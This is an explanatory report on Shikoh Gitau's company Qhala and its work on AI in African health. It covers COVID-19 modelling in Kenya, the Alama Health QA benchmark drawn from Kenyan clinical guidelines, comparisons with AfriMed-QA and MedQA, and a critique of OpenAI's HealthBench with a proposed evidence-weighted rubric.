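# Shikoh Gitau and Qhala on AI and digital health in Africa

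## Who Gitau and Qhala are, and the case they make

Shikoh Gitau is a Kenyan computer scientist and the chief executive of Qhala, a Nairobi company she founded in 2020 to advise governments, businesses and development organisations on digital technology. The company works in several fields, including health. Gitau and Qhala argue that data and AI can strengthen African health systems, provided each AI tool is tested against African diseases, treatment rules and languages before health workers rely on it.

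The tools are mostly large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and then answer questions and write in ordinary language. ChatGPT runs on one. Developers compare LLMs using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. One of the main medical uses on offer is clinical decision support, software that gives a health worker advice about a patient during the visit. In Kenya, that visit is often to a dispensary (Level 2 in the national classification) or a health centre (Level 3), which together provide much of the country's primary care. Staff there should follow clinical practice guidelines, which are official documents on how to diagnose and treat a condition in a given country or setting.

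Before Qhala, early in her career, Gitau helped develop M-Ganga, a mobile health platform for underserved areas, according to The Benchmark's *Dr Shikoh Gitau is redefining Africa's digital future through locally driven innovation*. She earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Cape Town, worked for Microsoft and Google, and joined the African Development Bank in 2015. With the bank, she contributed to a Digital Government Blueprint for Smart Africa, an intergovernmental body for digital policy. From September 2017 to January 2020 she worked at the Kenyan telephone company Safaricom, where she led its innovation hub, Alpha, as she recounts in CIO Africa's *Becoming Dr Shikoh Gitau* (May 2024). She is also a nonresident scholar in technology and international affairs at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, according to its profile *Shikoh Gitau*. She trained in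 computing, not medicine, so Qhala relies on physicians for much of the clinical expertise in its work, above all Fred Mutisya, the first author of its 2025 papers on medical AI.

### The health projects

Qhala's first major project was modelling COVID-19 for the Kenyan government. A few months before the pandemic, Gitau's team was developing a digital contact-tracing tool for cholera, according to Nation's *From Mathare slum to Kenya's Covid war room* (June 2021). When Kenya reported its first COVID-19 case in March 2020, she began working with two University of Nairobi academics: Thumbi Mwangi, an infectious disease epidemiologist, and Loice Ombajo, an infectious disease doctor at Kenyatta National Hospital. Their informal partnership became the university's Center for Epidemiological Modeling and Analysis (CEMA).

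Until then the government had relied on foreign data and projections that did not always fit Kenya. Officials asked when the country would reach 1,000 or 10,000 cases, and Mwangi and a doctoral student started with a simple model. According to CEMA, the group then combined local health records with population and movement data, compared scenarios for the timing of lockdowns, school closures and reopening, and briefed officials daily. According to Nation's *How UoN-based centre helps government manage Covid-19*, it also tracked the testing rate, the share of tests that were positive, and hospital beds against available staff.

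Accounts differ on Qhala's role in this work. The Benchmark credits the company and national agencies with building a dashboard for tracking data and planning the response. Metropol TV's *How Kenya's Qhala is Helping Govt Drive Digital Transformation* credits Qhala with leading development of the whole modelling platform, in partnership with the Ministry of Health and the university. CEMA names Gitau as one of three founders but attributes the modelling expertise to Mwangi. It seems safest to treat the work as joint.

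There is good evidence that the government used the analysis. University of Nairobi (2021) reported that Patrick Amoth, then acting Director General for Health, acknowledged the centre's role in official decisions when he presided over its launch. Gitau went much further, telling Nation that the scenarios Qhala compiled "informed the decision to lock down the country, saving countless lives". Maureen Mbaka, a senior official at the ICT ministry, also said at the launch that the centre's data had saved many lives. No published evaluation supports either statement. An evaluation would have to estimate what the government would have done without the scenarios, and many governments restricted movement that spring without a comparable team. Gitau has also said that Qhala began to build AI tools for the mental health crisis of the pandemic, but she gave no results for them.

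The work with the Kenya Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, came later and produced a test instead. Lacave (2024) reported in *How AI is transforming health care in Kenya amid rapid innovation* that Qhala organised two public consultations on AI in health in 2024, at which clinicians, regulators, innovators and researchers agreed that a collaborative approach rooted in Africa was needed. Mutisya, who attended both, was then a physician at Narok Hospital. He had taught himself to program and had co-founded Antimicro.ai, a separate venture that estimates how likely a bacterium is to resist a given antibiotic.

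By July 2025 Mutisya was writing for both Qhala and the medical association. *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) described Alama Health QA, a question set drawn from Kenyan guidelines. Co-authors included eight others from the medical association and staff of the Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. Twelve days later a smaller group posted *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025), a critique of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Both papers are about how to test an AI model, and neither is a trial with patients.

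Qhala's third line of work is teaching policymakers about AI, through an initiative called the Qhala Trust. The trust held an early class in Nairobi on 7 April 2025, according to Casure Concierge's *Building Responsible and Inclusive AI Governance in Africa* (2025). Qhala and Apolitical's *AI Masterclass for Policymakers* describes the format as a free six-hour session with case studies and discussions, plus online material from Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants. Between late 2025 and early 2026, the trust held further classes in Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya, each with 30 to 60 participants.

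Two Qhala staff members have written up the results. In *Implementing AI Literacy Programs for Policymakers*, Mucha reports that many officials could not at first tell AI from ordinary automation or digitisation, and that they learned more from simulations and case studies than from lectures. He concludes that such training significantly improves understanding, based on what facilitators observed and what participants said afterwards. He gives no before-and-after test scores and no example of a class changing a later decision.

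The link to health is also weak. In *Ethical AI Governance for African Policymakers* (2026), Abiero describes seven use cases from the Pretoria class and a Lagos exercise about a transport ministry. None of the seven use cases is medical. They include a population register, leak detection in water pipes and the allocation of radio spectrum. If the classes help patients, they do so indirectly, by helping officials better understand the medical software they buy and regulate.

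### What AI and data could do

Gitau's strongest statements about benefit concern public health planning more than the treatment of individual patients. In June 2021 she argued for open data because a data scientist, a journalist, an economist and an epidemiologist will each read the same figures differently. She argued that many readers will expose errors and biases, whereas a small group with sole access can tell the public whatever it likes. In later remarks carried by Metropol TV, she called the COVID-19 dashboard "a gamechanger" because it showed policymakers how such tools can help in a crisis.

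Gitau has been enthusiastic but general about AI. In June 2025 she told a session of the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting, that AI is not a passing fad but "a consequential technology for our generation", according to the captions in IGF's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025). Carnegie's summary of her most recent interview, Jahangeer and Gitau's *Building Global Tech Solutions from Kenya* (27 May 2026), lists healthcare among the fields she discussed and gives her themes as human-centred innovation and technology grounded in real-world problems. These are design principles rather than forecasts that a particular tool will improve a particular health outcome.

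Others in Kenya have made a more concrete case for how AI could help patients. Africa has on average three doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 34 in high-income countries, and Lacave presents AI as a way to extend what the existing staff can do. Beatrice Gatumia, a programme director at the health charity AMREF, told her that an LLM could help health workers in remote areas decide on specific cases, but only with a great deal of data and money. Qhala's benchmark work presupposes this argument for clinical decision support, because there is no need to test a model that clinics wouldn't want.

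### What must be in place first

Gitau's case starts with data. She recalled telling a conference in 2023 that "we don't have AI in Africa" because there was not enough data to train models. In the same article she says that the rest of the world lacks data like Africa's, and that Africans should trade access to it for computing capacity and training. The two remarks are consistent if the continent has plenty of valuable information that nobody has yet collected and labelled in usable form. The gap is visible in one field in Antimicro.ai, which uses a Pfizer database of more than 850,000 bacterial samples from 83 countries. Only 2% of the samples come from sub-Saharan Africa.

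Abiero also points to infrastructure, putting Africa's share of the world's high-performance computing below 1%, compared with roughly 90% for the United States and China. Gitau told the IGF session that researchers and start-ups cannot pay commercial rates for this capacity, so governments and other organisations should fund the early stages and private companies should invest alongside them.

She also said there that many African AI pilots get no traction, and blamed a market that does not understand what AI is. She may be right, which would justify Qhala's classes. But a pilot can also fail because the tool is not much use, does not fit the clinic's records, or has no budget once the grant runs out. Gitau offered no evidence to separate these explanations, and they call for different remedies, since teaching people about AI will not fix a tool that gives bad advice.

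Gitau, who sells policy advice, told the session that not every country needs a national AI strategy, and that some should start with a set of principles or a simple policy framework. A governance toolkit launched in April 2025 helps officials choose. Abiero's roadmap, which follows the African Union's, does put national strategies in its opening phase. The recommendations in Abiero's brief that matter most for medicine are about purchasing and oversight. Governments should test vendors' claims in a controlled setting before deploying a system widely, pay for African-language data and local benchmarks, and set up independent bodies to keep evaluating AI systems throughout their use. All of this requires trained officials, since in her words "decision-makers cannot govern what they do not understand".

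### What could go wrong

Gitau warns most often about imported solutions. Ready-made products "often ignore local context", she said in the interview that Metropol TV quoted, and Qhala offers custom, research-based services instead. The company funds itself through projects and consulting, and its partners include the Gates Foundation, Microsoft, Huawei and Amazon Web Services. It therefore has a commercial interest in the view that foreign tools need local work. The view may still be right, but that interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who have no such stake.

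At the IGF session she extended this worry from products to rules, asking who drafts Africa's AI policies and whether they have Africa at heart. In 2026 Abiero gave a longer list of concerns: biased systems, foreign firms that extract African data and cheap labour, misinformation, lost entry-level jobs, and data centres that strain water and power supplies. Her main example of bias is facial recognition, which makes more errors on darker-skinned people, especially women.

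Lacave gives a medical example, warning that LLMs built on other regions' data could lead to diagnostic errors, since populations differ in how they respond to treatment. Gatumia told her in October 2024 that some Kenyan practitioners were already consulting ChatGPT on medical decisions. Untested use had thus begun without anyone's permission, so the practical choice was never between tested AI and no AI. Local testing also takes time, and if a tool does help, short-staffed clinics go without it during the test. How much that delay matters depends on how good the tools are, which only studies in clinics can settle.

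### The argument from licensing examinations

The fullest statement of why local tests should come first is an unsigned essay, Qhala's *Beyond the Benchmark*. It starts from the way countries admit doctors. Laid out in steps, with the unstated one supplied, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Doctors must pass a local assessment before they may practise in a country. A Kenyan-trained doctor who wants to work in the United States sits the United States Medical Licensing Examination; Britain and Australia have their own equivalents.
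2. These examinations are not arbitrary. They reflect national priorities, clinical practice and patient populations, because good medicine differs from place to place.
3. The benchmarks that developers use for medical LLMs reflect English-language health systems, Western disease burdens, and journals and examinations from far away.
4. A pass in one setting is weak evidence of competence in another, for an AI model as for a doctor. (This is the unstated step.)
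5. Therefore a medical AI tool needs an assessment built for the place where people will use it.

To support its claim that medicine is local, Qhala cites a study that found more than 90 clinical guidelines in use in Kenyan primary care. It also describes a nurse who sees a feverish child, consults the health ministry's protocol and speaks Luo, Hausa or Amharic. The figure of 90 shows how much written guidance there is, but the argument depends on how often that guidance differs from what an LLM would advise anyway. If Kenyan and American advice agreed on nearly everything, a foreign benchmark would work reasonably well. The two plainly will not always agree on malaria or on which of the drugs in a dispensary to use, but the overall size of the gap would have to be measured.

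The essay's premise that medicine is local also supports a set of national tests more naturally than the single African one suggested by its subtitle, *Why Africa Needs Its Own Way of Evaluating Health AI*. Kisumu, Kano and Kigali, the three cities Qhala names, are in different countries with separate health ministries, so by the essay's own logic a continental benchmark could be a poor guide to any one of those countries. Qhala itself criticizes AfriMed-QA, an earlier African benchmark, for remaining in English.

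A more serious problem is the comparison between a model and a doctor. We can learn something about a human candidate from a written examination because we can take so much else for granted. Anyone who passes has also spent years on wards, can see that a child is getting worse, and usually knows when to call for help. An LLM can answer the same questions without this experience or judgement. *Position*, a 2025 paper by Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues for the machine learning conference ICML, criticises medical benchmarks for relying arbitrarily on licensing-examination questions. It asks developers to prioritise construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The same objection would apply to an examination with Kenyan questions, which would fix only the lack of local content.

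Countries also do not license doctors on a written exam alone. In Kenya, as in most places, new graduates work as interns under supervision before they receive full registration, and a regulator can later suspend them. The analogy therefore supports much more than a benchmark. It supports a local test, then a period in which clinicians check the tool's advice on real patients, then continued monitoring with the power to withdraw the tool. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) propose something similar in a survey of medical LLM evaluation. They note that strong benchmark scores do not readily translate into safe clinical performance, and they tie the evidence required to how much a system is allowed to do. Their scale rises from tools that only supply information to tools that summarise or combine records, then decision support, then agents that act under supervision. Abiero also calls for trial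 settings and lifelong evaluation, so Qhala's policy brief goes further on this point than the analogy to examinations in its essay.

Another difference favours stricter testing for machines. A doctor who passes is still the same person a year later, but developers replace their models every few months, and one version's pass is little guarantee of how the next will perform.

Finally, a licensing examination has force because a public authority can refuse the licence. Qhala is a company and the Kenya Medical Association a professional body, and neither can bar a tool from clinics. Meanwhile, the public bodies are becoming users of AI themselves. Ngugi (2026) reported in August, in *Inside Taifa Care, Kenya's Plan to Track Pregnancy, Birth and Child Health*, that Kenya's Digital Health Agency is developing Taifa Care, an AI-powered system to follow maternal, child and reproductive health.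 On 21 November 2026 the Ministry of Health announced that it was exploring AI for clinical decisions, diagnosis and disease surveillance.

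## The Kenyan question set and the comparison with other medical tests

Alama Health QA is the closest Qhala has come to the local examination its essay calls for. Mutisya and colleagues described it in a paper dated 19 July 2025. It contains thousands of questions with answers, in English and Swahili, on common outpatient conditions in Level 2 and Level 3 care. An LLM wrote the first drafts from Kenya's guidelines, whereas medical question sets often start from old examination papers.

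### How the team built Alama Health QA

The method behind it is retrieval-augmented generation. An LLM on its own answers from whatever it absorbed in training, which may be out of date or reflect American practice. With retrieval-augmented generation, a search program first finds relevant passages in a chosen collection of documents, and the LLM then writes with those passages in front of it. Developers mostly use the method to answer questions. The Qhala team used it to write them:

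1. The team digitised the guidelines and cut them into short passages.
2. They indexed the passages so that a computer could search them by meaning as well as by exact wording. Software typically does this by turning each passage into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A search for "child with fever" can then find a passage on paediatric malaria.
3. They gave passages to Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite, a small Google model, and prompted it to write realistic cases, multiple-choice questions and answers with reasons.
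4. Kenyan physicians revised the drafts and helped to write the set.
5. Experts carried out a blinded review, checking that the questions were accurate, clear and culturally appropriate.

If a passage sets out malaria treatment by body weight, the model might invent a 12-kilogram child with a positive test, ask for the right dose, take the correct option from the passage and make up plausible wrong ones. Anyone who disputes the answer can check it against the guideline. When the ministry changes the rule, the team can find and rewrite the affected questions, which is much harder with old examination papers.

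The drafting is the weak point, because a model can have the right page and still use it poorly. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, gives an example from question answering. Better search software raised the precision of the retrieved passages on Kenyan cases from 0.270 to 0.396, but the answers still contained only about an eighth of the key facts. The model did slightly better with no passages at all, at 0.178. That assistant runs on a very small model, and answering questions is a different task from drafting them, so the result does not apply directly to Alama. But it suggests that the quality of the set depends heavily on the physicians who revised it. A count of the drafts they corrected or rejected would show how much it depends on them.

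Physicians may also miss questions that echo the wording of the guidelines they came from. Ren (2026), in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, had an LLM write 3,185 questions from passages in maternal health guidelines, and warned that such questions tend to repeat the passage's wording. This gives an artificial advantage to software that searches by meaning. With Alama, too, a clinical tool that looks up Kenyan guidelines may find the right passage more easily in the test than in a clinic, where a nurse describes the patient in her own words. Ren also notes that each of these questions rests on a single passage. Real patients can have malaria and malnutrition at once, and the advice for the two may be in different documents.

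### The added measures and the missing scores

Mutisya and colleagues wanted to measure more than the share of correct answers. Their Needle in the Haystack measure tests whether a model can spot a rare case, and Decision Points tests its logic step by step. They also proposed measuring how well a model adapts to context, which in a dispensary could mean changing the advice when a drug or laboratory test is unavailable. All three measures seem more relevant to a nurse's needs than the percentage of correct answers.

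They are also harder to mark, because someone has to judge a chain of reasoning, while a computer can mark a multiple-choice answer by its letter. Developers increasingly leave the judging to another LLM. According to the survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM grader gave different scores to the same answers when researchers ran it again. If Alama's reasoning scores come from an LLM grader, they will need repeated runs and a check against physicians' marks.

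The abstract reports "significant performance gaps" for LLMs on local scenarios, but it does not give scores or name the models tested. It says the finding agrees with earlier evidence that LLMs are less accurate on African medical content than on American benchmarks. The best-known figures in that evidence are from AfriMed-QA.

### What AfriMed-QA found

For *AfriMed-QA* (2024), Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues recruited 621 contributors from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries, who wrote 15,275 questions in English across 32 specialties. About 4,000 are multiple-choice, 1,200 ask for a short written answer and 10,000 are questions a patient might ask. The organisers told clinicians to use only African sources, with no material from American examination courses, and limited each contributor to 300 questions. Google Research, a partner in the project, says that the health organisation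 PATH and the Gates Foundation supported it.

The team then tested 30 LLMs. On the multiple-choice questions from experts, accuracy ranged from 17% for Gemma-2B, the smallest model, to 79% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 8.86 percentage points lower on the African questions than on MedQA, a set drawn from American licensing examinations. The gap was 5.57 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.5 points for Gemma-2B. These gaps are more interesting than the scores, which are of little use for choosing a model today because the models are now several generations old.

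Olatunji and colleagues think the models' training data may explain it, and they give sensible reasons why medicine differs by place. For example, some communities vaccinate children at a different age because clinics are hard to reach, and cancer patients often seek care later than in Western countries. But the models did better on questions that mentioned an African city or country than on those that did not, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Trainees wrote most of the questions with place names, so these may have been easier. The team calls the result counter-intuitive and says it needs further investigation.

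At least two other things could produce a gap even if the medicine were no different. MedQA had been public for years, so the models may have been trained on some of its questions. Some AfriMed-QA questions are also faulty. When Ren reused the set, the multiple-choice part needed cleaning because some questions had more than one correct option and others repeated the text of the correct answer under a second letter. On the second kind, a model can choose the right answer and still be marked wrong. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from such faults.

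It is also unclear whether the African questions would have changed anyone's choice of model. Newer GPT versions did better than older ones on both tests, and large general models did better than small ones. A health ministry choosing by MedQA alone might well have picked the same product, but it would have overestimated how well the product would perform. Knowing about that overestimate is still useful, particularly for a clinic with poor internet access that has to run a small model on its own device, because those models did worst.

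### The comparison in *Mind the Gap*

Three days after the Alama paper, the same sixteen authors posted *Mind the Gap* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025), which compares their question set with others. They reviewed 31 papers that had evaluated LLMs on medical questions and identified 19 question sets. They profiled six in detail, counting how often particular diseases came up, and had experts rate them blind. The question set sizes below, except for Alama's, come from Olatunji and colleagues.

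| Question set | Number of questions | Where the questions come from |
|---|---|---|
| Alama Health QA | "thousands" | Kenyan national guidelines |
| AfriMed-QA | 15,275 | Contributors in 16 African countries |
| MedQA | 12,723 | American licensing examinations |
| MedMCQA | 193,155 | Indian medical examinations |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | Medical research articles |
| MMLU, medical subjects only | part of 15,908 | A general academic test in 57 subjects |

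Alama accounted for more than 40% of all mentions of neglected tropical diseases across the six sets. Malaria made up 7.7% of its content, tuberculosis 5.2% and HIV 4.1%. Sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder common in much of Africa, did not appear in three of the sets.

The 40% and the 7.7% measure different things. A hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, 7.7% of them about malaria, would have 77 malaria questions. A set of 10,000 questions, 1% of them about malaria, would have 100. The larger set would have 56% of the malaria questions in the two sets combined, but the proportion about malaria would be almost eight times as high in the smaller set.

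Whether the share or the number of malaria questions matters more depends on how people use the test. If they report one overall score, the share matters more, because a model that gets every malaria question wrong loses 7.7 points on the first set but only one point on the second, which hardly anyone would notice. If they score the malaria questions separately, the number matters more, and the second set is slightly better. A developer could therefore make a decent malaria test by filtering a big foreign set, provided the answers agree with Kenyan guidelines. Ren did something similar for maternal and child health and got 18,508 questions from MedMCQA alone.

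The 40% share is hard to interpret without knowing how the team counted. AfriMed-QA, MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA have about 222,000 questions between them. Suppose Alama has 5,000. If the team counted every question in every set, a 40% share would mean neglected tropical diseases come up roughly thirty times as often in Alama as in the others. If the team took an equal sample from each of the six sets, it would mean they come up a little over three times as often.

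The sickle cell result makes it seem more likely that the team searched only a sample of the questions. Four of the six sets have thousands of questions, so at least one of those four must be among the three with no mention of the disease. That would be odd if the team had searched every question, since sickle cell disease is a standard topic in American medical teaching too. A sample or a narrow search term would explain it more easily. If so, "absent" means only that the disease was absent from what the team searched, which is a weaker finding.

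Alama's share also depends on which other sets are in the comparison. *TRINDs* (Tomašev, Ghate and colleagues, 2024) presents a test built around 52 tropical and infectious diseases, which was not among the six sets. Including it would have lowered Alama's share.

*Mind the Gap* introduces malaria, HIV, tuberculosis and sickle cell disease together with the neglected tropical diseases, so it is unclear whether the 40% includes them. *Rethinking neglected tropical diseases* (Grijsen, Yangaza and colleagues, 2025) describes the neglected tropical diseases as a group of 21 that mainly affect poor communities and reach about 1.7 billion people. Malaria, HIV and tuberculosis are not normally in the group. An encyclopedia entry, doc.surf's *Neglected tropical diseases*, contrasts them with it as the "big three", which get more money for treatment and research. Sickle cell disease is not an infection.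 If the 40% includes these four diseases, much of it could be malaria, and the figure would show little about how well Alama covers neglected conditions such as sleeping sickness or river blindness.

A low count in a foreign test is also weaker evidence of regional bias than it looks. *ADRD-Bench* (2026) reports a similar count for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, which are a major concern in rich countries. Only 41 of the 6,765 questions (0.61%) in HEAD-QA, a set based on Spanish health examinations, were about these conditions. Medicine covers so many diseases that most get a small share of any general test. Showing bias would require comparing each disease's share of the questions with its share of illness, and checking whether African diseases fall further short than others.

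The same comparison would show whether 7.7% is the right share for malaria in a Kenyan test. It may be too low for a dispensary near Lake Victoria, where malaria is common, and too high for one in the highlands around Nairobi. A test could also give extra weight to conditions where a wrong answer is most dangerous, even if they are rare. The right weighting can't be determined from guidelines alone, because the number of passages about a disease reflects how complicated its treatment is as well as how many people have it.

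### What coverage can and cannot show

The experts in *Mind the Gap* rated Alama highest of the six tests for relevance and for alignment with guidelines. The alignment result was close to guaranteed, because the team wrote the questions from guidelines and then made guideline alignment one of the criteria. An excellent question from an American examination may still do badly on that criterion. The alignment rating is a useful check that the drafting worked, but it does not show that Alama is a better test in any wider sense.

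Blinding helps less here than it would in a drug trial, because raters can recognise a case set in a Kenyan health centre, and PubMedQA's questions about research findings look nothing like clinical cases. The team that built Alama also chose the criteria and ran the comparison. The ratings may still be right, since Kenyan physicians probably would find Kenyan questions more relevant, but ratings from outsiders using criteria the team hadn't chosen would be more convincing.

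*Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) checks alignment more exactly, by examining the 1,135 scoring criteria of HealthBench Professional, a relative of OpenAI's HealthBench, one at a time. The researchers set aside 150 criteria that were not clinical, then had an AI system search authoritative guidelines for a passage supporting each of the other 985. It found one for 881 of them, about 89%, and a contradicting guideline for 28. Alama would suit this kind of audit very well because every question began with a passage, so an auditor would need only the questions and the passages.

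*Mind the Gap* supports the claim that popular benchmarks contain little about some diseases that matter in Africa. Qhala's larger case also requires that models which do well on those benchmarks do badly on the missing diseases, and that a good score on Alama goes with safe advice to patients. Even a perfect audit of the benchmarks would not test either claim. A model may answer malaria questions well even though MedQA contains few of them, because models learn from far more text than any benchmark contains. Correct test answers are also weak evidence of safe care, as with licensing examinations. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, cites evidence that models which excel in multiple-choice examinations struggle to gather the right information and follow guidelines.

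How well models score is easily confused with what the tests contain. Datamation, a technology news site, wrote that performance "fell off a cliff" when AI models met African medical scenarios, then quoted *Mind the Gap* on how benchmarks underrepresent African diseases, as if the two were one finding. For the best models in AfriMed-QA, the drop in performance was between five and nine points.

Outsiders can't yet settle the question for Alama, because Qhala does not appear to have released the set and no later evaluation seems to have used it. Ren's June 2026 collection draws on seven sources, including AfriMed-QA and 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses, but not Alama. Its absence may not reflect its quality, since Ren wanted questions written by experts and an LLM drafted Alama's. A month later, *Aletheia* (2026), a paper on a clinical decision support tool in Uganda, said it could not compare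 the tool directly with earlier work, partly because standardised African clinical benchmarks were still lacking. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, a Rwandan study from February 2026, says that AfriMed-QA fills a critical gap but that test sets reflecting care in low-resource settings are scarce.

One good reason to keep a test private is that developers can train their models on a public one. According to Georgia Tech, Google used AfriMed-QA both to train and to evaluate MedGemma, its medical model. That may well have made MedGemma better for African users, but its AfriMed-QA score is now harder to compare with the score of a model that never trained on the set. Qhala could avoid this problem by publishing only a few hundred questions with their source passages, so that others can check the quality, and keeping the rest private to test outside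 models itself.

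## The critique of OpenAI's HealthBench and the proposed alternative

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, which grades replies written in ordinary language rather than answers to multiple-choice questions. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a version that anyone can run.

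The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. Physicians have written a rubric of criteria for each conversation. A criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something the reply should contain, and as little as minus 10 if it describes something the reply should not. The rubrics contain more than 48,000 criteria in all. A second LLM, the grader, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive points.

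The guide's example is a question about starting insulin from a 45-year-old woman with diabetes who is scared of needles. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult someone about the dose, for a maximum of 22. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. A reply that ignored her fear and invented a fact, but did everything else, would get 5 + 7 + 4 − 8 = 8 points, or 36% of the maximum.

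About a fifth of HealthBench's conversations (1,097) fall under a global health theme, which tests whether a reply suits the local setting and its resources, so OpenAI had considered the problem that concerns Qhala.

### The objections and the evidence for them

Mutisya, Gitau and three Qhala colleagues posted their critique on 31 July 2025. They credit HealthBench with transparent rubrics and realistic dialogues, but object to the basis of the rubrics. According to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the Qhala team worked from HealthBench's published documents and from Kenyan, South African and WHO guidelines, without running a model. Most of the numbers relevant to the team's objections come from other researchers, often later ones.

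Their main objection is that the criteria record expert opinion when they should record strong clinical evidence. A doctor's opinion can reflect regional habits or personal quirks, and the rubric then treats it as the right answer. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, by Kaul and Khurshid, gives some support for this objection. In 5,105 cases, two clinicians had judged whether a HealthBench reply was factually accurate, and they disagreed in 1,258, about a quarter. These clinicians were applying a criterion rather than writing one, but the result suggests that a single doctor's judgement is an unreliable standard.

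OpenAI partly guarded against this with a subset of HealthBench that has 3,671 conversations and tests only 34 behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed. That should remove most personal quirks, but not habits that most of the physicians share.

Opinion and guidelines also overlap more than the critique implies. Kaul and Khurshid found guideline support for most of the clinical criteria in HealthBench's successor. Doctors in practice follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time, so the two researchers suspect that doctors fall back on official texts when asked to write criteria. Kaul and Khurshid regard this as a fault, so their complaint is nearly the opposite of Qhala's.

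The Qhala team also warns that automated grading may add bias. OpenAI reported that its original grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other, which is a weak standard if clinicians disagree so often. The grader and both clinicians gave the same verdict in 3,380 of the 5,105 cases. Even if every unanimous verdict was right, the grader's accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 100%, depending on how often it was right in the other cases.

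A more specific worry is length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers on a Chinese benchmark with similar scoring, and scores rose with length. This may help explain why, in OpenAI's own paper, physicians writing without AI scored 13% on HealthBench while the models of April 2025 scored 49%. It seems more likely that many of the physicians' replies were short than that they were poor, since 39% of the criteria reward completeness.

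*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, provides the best count of benchmark questions about tropical diseases. It classified 18,707 consumer questions from six benchmarks, including HealthBench, and found 39 about malaria (0.21%) and 25 about tuberculosis (0.13%). Even if all 39 malaria questions came from HealthBench, they would make up less than 1% of its conversations. However, the count excludes questions from health professionals. Some of the scarcity is also not specific to tropical diseases, since high blood pressure, which is commonly treated in American primary care, accounted for only 0.7% of the questions.

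The last objection is that HealthBench may mark down advice that is correct under local guidelines. Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, saw this in India when they tested Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot on sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. The chatbot answered 244 of 330 HealthBench questions, and the grader consistently gave its answers low scores. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, the chatbot named low-mercury fish sold in India, such as rohu and katla, and lost points because the rubric required a largely American list. When asked about the law on breastfeeding in public, it correctly described Indian law, but the rubric required American law.

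Some caution is needed because the two reviewers who judged the answers were co-authors, as were staff of the charity that runs the chatbot. The breastfeeding question also didn't name a country, so a general assistant probably should cover several. The rubric fails when someone uses it to judge a tool built for one place, as a Kenyan buyer would.

Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) measured the regional gap in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*. The team, mostly at Google Research, used BMJ Best Practice, a British clinical reference work with American and international editions. The editions differed on 82 of the 354 topics, and the team built 731 pairs of cases from those 82. Seven Gemini models followed the American guidance 11.1 percentage points more often than the international guidance. The international edition draws heavily on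 British and European sources, so the gap for Kenya could be larger or smaller.

### What the team proposes

Mutisya, Gitau and their colleagues would keep HealthBench's open rubrics and its physicians, but anchor the scoring in clinical practice guidelines. The proposal has four parts:

1. **Links to dated guidelines.** Each criterion would point to a passage in a particular version of a guideline. As with Alama's questions, the maintainers could then find whatever a change in the guideline affected.
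2. **Weights for evidence.** Criteria with better evidence would count for more, using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The World Health Organization and the Cochrane reviews of medical research use this system, as HIT Consultant (2026), a trade news site, notes. Reviewers rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and lose marks if they are small, badly run or inconsistent. The reviewers judge separately how strong the recommendation should be.
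3. **Local overrides.** Context could overrule a general recommendation. If a guideline called for a blood test that a dispensary cannot do, a reply that referred the patient elsewhere could still earn the points.
4. **Later outcomes.** What happened to patients weeks or months afterwards would feed back into the scoring. If people kept returning uncured after a recommended treatment, recommending it would earn less.

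The team uses the term "reward functions" because it is considering training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring rule grades them, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *CLR-voyance* (2026) applies this method to hospital decision support, with rubrics that draw on HealthBench's 34 agreed behaviours.

A bad criterion does more harm in training than in a test, where it makes a score slightly wrong. Training pushes the model towards whatever earns points, so a bad criterion changes the advice the model gives. If mentioning an unnecessary scan earns 5 points, the model will mention the scan to patients.

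In an invented example of the weighting, a mother asks about a child with diarrhoea, and the rubric has two criteria worth 10 points each. Giving oral rehydration solution has strong evidence, so its weight is 1.0. Returning to the clinic after two days rests on opinion, so its weight is 0.3. The weighted maximum is 10 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.3 = 13.

| What the answer includes | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
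|---|---|---|
| Only the rehydration solution | 10/20 = 50% | 10/13 = 77% |
| Only the return visit | 10/20 = 50% | 3/13 = 23% |

Training with the unweighted rule would not favor either answer, but the weighted rule scores rehydration more than three times as high as the other.

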